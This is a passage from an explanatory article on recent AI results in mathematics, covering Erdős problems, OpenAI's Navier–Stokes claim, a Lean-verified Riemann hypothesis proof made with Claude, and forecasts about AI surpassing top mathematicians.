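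| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest member, $N$, of such a set with $n$ members must always be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$:

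$$N \ge c \cdot 2^n$$

The best earlier constructions reached about 0.22 times $2^n$. Astra proved that large enough sets can get below any positive fraction of $2^n$, so no positive $c$ works.

Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at these five problems, but in none of its 172 attempts at 56 others. If each of those 172 attempts had a 2% chance of success, the chance of all of them failing would be only about 3%. So a few more attempts at a similar price would probably not have helped much on most of the set.

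The five solutions give Timbers's argument evidence it had lacked, by showing that a model's attempts can succeed, sometimes reliably, on problems that experts had left unsolved. A problem may be open only because nobody has spent long enough on it, but most of the problems Bloom chose had received a great deal of attention in recent decades. The results don't show how much of Astra's ability came from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

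By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the new solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In that release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public. Many came with Lean proofs. The company warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Epoch AI counts the Erdős problems from this release as solved and links to the Lean proofs and papers. There seems to be no comparable assessment of the whole collection, so the count doesn't show how many results are correct, new or important.

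Even a correct proof needs to be checked for novelty. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had instead found existing solutions in the literature that Bloom's website had not yet listed.

The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, objected more broadly in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not." A company that solves 700 problems out of 1,000 has a much better method than one that solves 700 out of 100,000. Epoch AI's test avoids this problem because Bloom chose the 68 questions in advance and the results include every failure.

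### The Navier–Stokes claim

The model behind the manuscripts had already produced a more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid with velocity $u$, pressure $p$ and viscosity $\nu$ moves under an outside force $f$. For a fluid of constant density, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu \Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

The question is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found such a breakdown.

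The agents' solution is a vortex that becomes thinner and faster until its speed is infinite. It depends on a specially designed force $f$. The institute's wording of the problem allows a smooth force, and OpenAI says the result confirms the two versions of the problem known as statements C and D, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem*. But many mathematicians regard the case without a force as the central question, and Lean can't settle which statement matters.

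OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof, which passed the checker. Later in September, Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, said he didn't think any person had completely verified the proof, Science News reported. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled, and in December the institute still referred to "claims". By early December no flaw was known, but the institute had not endorsed the proof. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

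On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper that claims a breakdown with $f = 0$. The paper depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, and nobody outside the team had reported checking the result, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Buckmaster had earlier suspected OpenAI of using his information without permission, which the company denied. If the agents built on unpublished human ideas, their solution would be weaker evidence of what search can do.

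According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the agents reached their solution in 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is roughly 15 million times as many as R1 used on an average competition problem. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century. Translating the proof into Lean took another 17 hours. The speed came at least partly from an enormous rate of search, and these figures don't show whether the agents gained more from each step than an expert would.

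OpenAI also tried the other open Millennium problems and a few other problems. These attempts used most of the remaining 170 billion tokens, and the company did not announce a solution to another Millennium problem.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Also on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function that for inputs $s$ greater than 1 is the sum

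$$\zeta(s) = \frac{1}{1^s} + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \dots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, where it has infinitely many zeros. Some lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on the line where the real part of $s$ is one half. Their positions determine how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from the standard estimate.

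The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, or 340,000 pages at 50 lines a page. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two other programs confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

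This is much stronger confirmation than the Navier–Stokes results have received. On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) described the announcement that a proof had been "found and formally verified" as historic, but said it would be arduous for people to understand the proof rigorously. The institute has not decided whether to award the prize.

The proof is less clear evidence of what a machine can do alone. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler problem he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me". Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis in August, and it failed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo. If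 it is correct, he reached the same result without AI.

### How close Barnett's forecast is to coming true

Barnett forecast a 3-in-5 chance that AI would surpass the top mathematicians by the end of 2027, and his Epoch AI essay describes the test for this. An AI working by itself receives an arbitrary mathematical statement and has 30 days to correctly prove or disprove it. The AI passes if its average success rate is higher than any individual mathematician could achieve in the same time.

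The word "arbitrary" makes the test easier for a machine with broad knowledge. Suppose the statements come equally from 20 fields, and a specialist can settle 60% of them in her own field but 5% in each of the others. Her average is just under 8%. An AI that settles 20% in every field would score higher overall than any such specialist, even if every field had one who was three times as good as the AI in that field.

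The best evidence on ordinary research questions comes from First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had solved but not published. In the second round, four AI systems tried ten problems, and expert referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of them. Probably few mathematicians could do as well across ten unfamiliar topics, though the project didn't test this. Astra solved only 3% of the 68 Erdős problems, but it had three days for each, and an individual mathematician might well solve none in 30 days.

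The best systems are probably close to meeting Barnett's test, and may already meet it. Nobody has shown this, because a fair comparison would need a random sample of statements and leading mathematicians willing to spend 30 days on each one. The Riemann proof wouldn't count, since Alpöge guided the search. With more than a year left, Barnett's 60% now looks, if anything, too low.

### Questions and theories

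Lean can check a proof, but no program can decide whether a question is worth asking or a definition will be useful. Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own work, figuring out what the crucial lemmas (intermediate results) should say is often much harder than proving them. He describes his research as looking for the simplest situation that mathematicians don't understand, with problem-solving secondary. By this standard, a model that solved all 68 Erdős problems would still not have done the hardest part of a mathematician's work.

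Tao's view gives famous problems more weight. In March 2026, he said mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. If he is right, a system rewarded only for correct proofs could develop new theory because a proof requires it. People will not know whether the Riemann proof contains such a theory until they understand the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that an overlooked small change to existing methods can solve even a famous problem.

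Some evidence suggests that models can find interesting results they weren't asked for. In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but produced a different result about the zeros while trying. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a number theorist check it. But people had chosen the subject, and Anthropic's mathematicians worked out how the result related to earlier research.

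Mathematicians also disagree about how much a proof is worth if nobody understands it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98% or 99% sure that Alpöge's proof was correct. He was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules call for broad acceptance based on understanding as well as correctness. Bloom's work on problem 1 gives an idea of what understanding a proof involves. Astra's proof used matrices, but Bloom found lattices (regular arrangements of points) more natural and reworked the proof to use them.

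Developers could try to reward theory-building with a numerical score, such as how much a new set of definitions shortens existing Lean proofs. But a search for the shortest proofs might favour definitions that save lines without making anything clearer. It would also miss theories whose main value lies in questions nobody has asked yet. Other mathematicians might need ten years to find out whether such a theory is useful, which would make testing it slower than most laboratory experiments.
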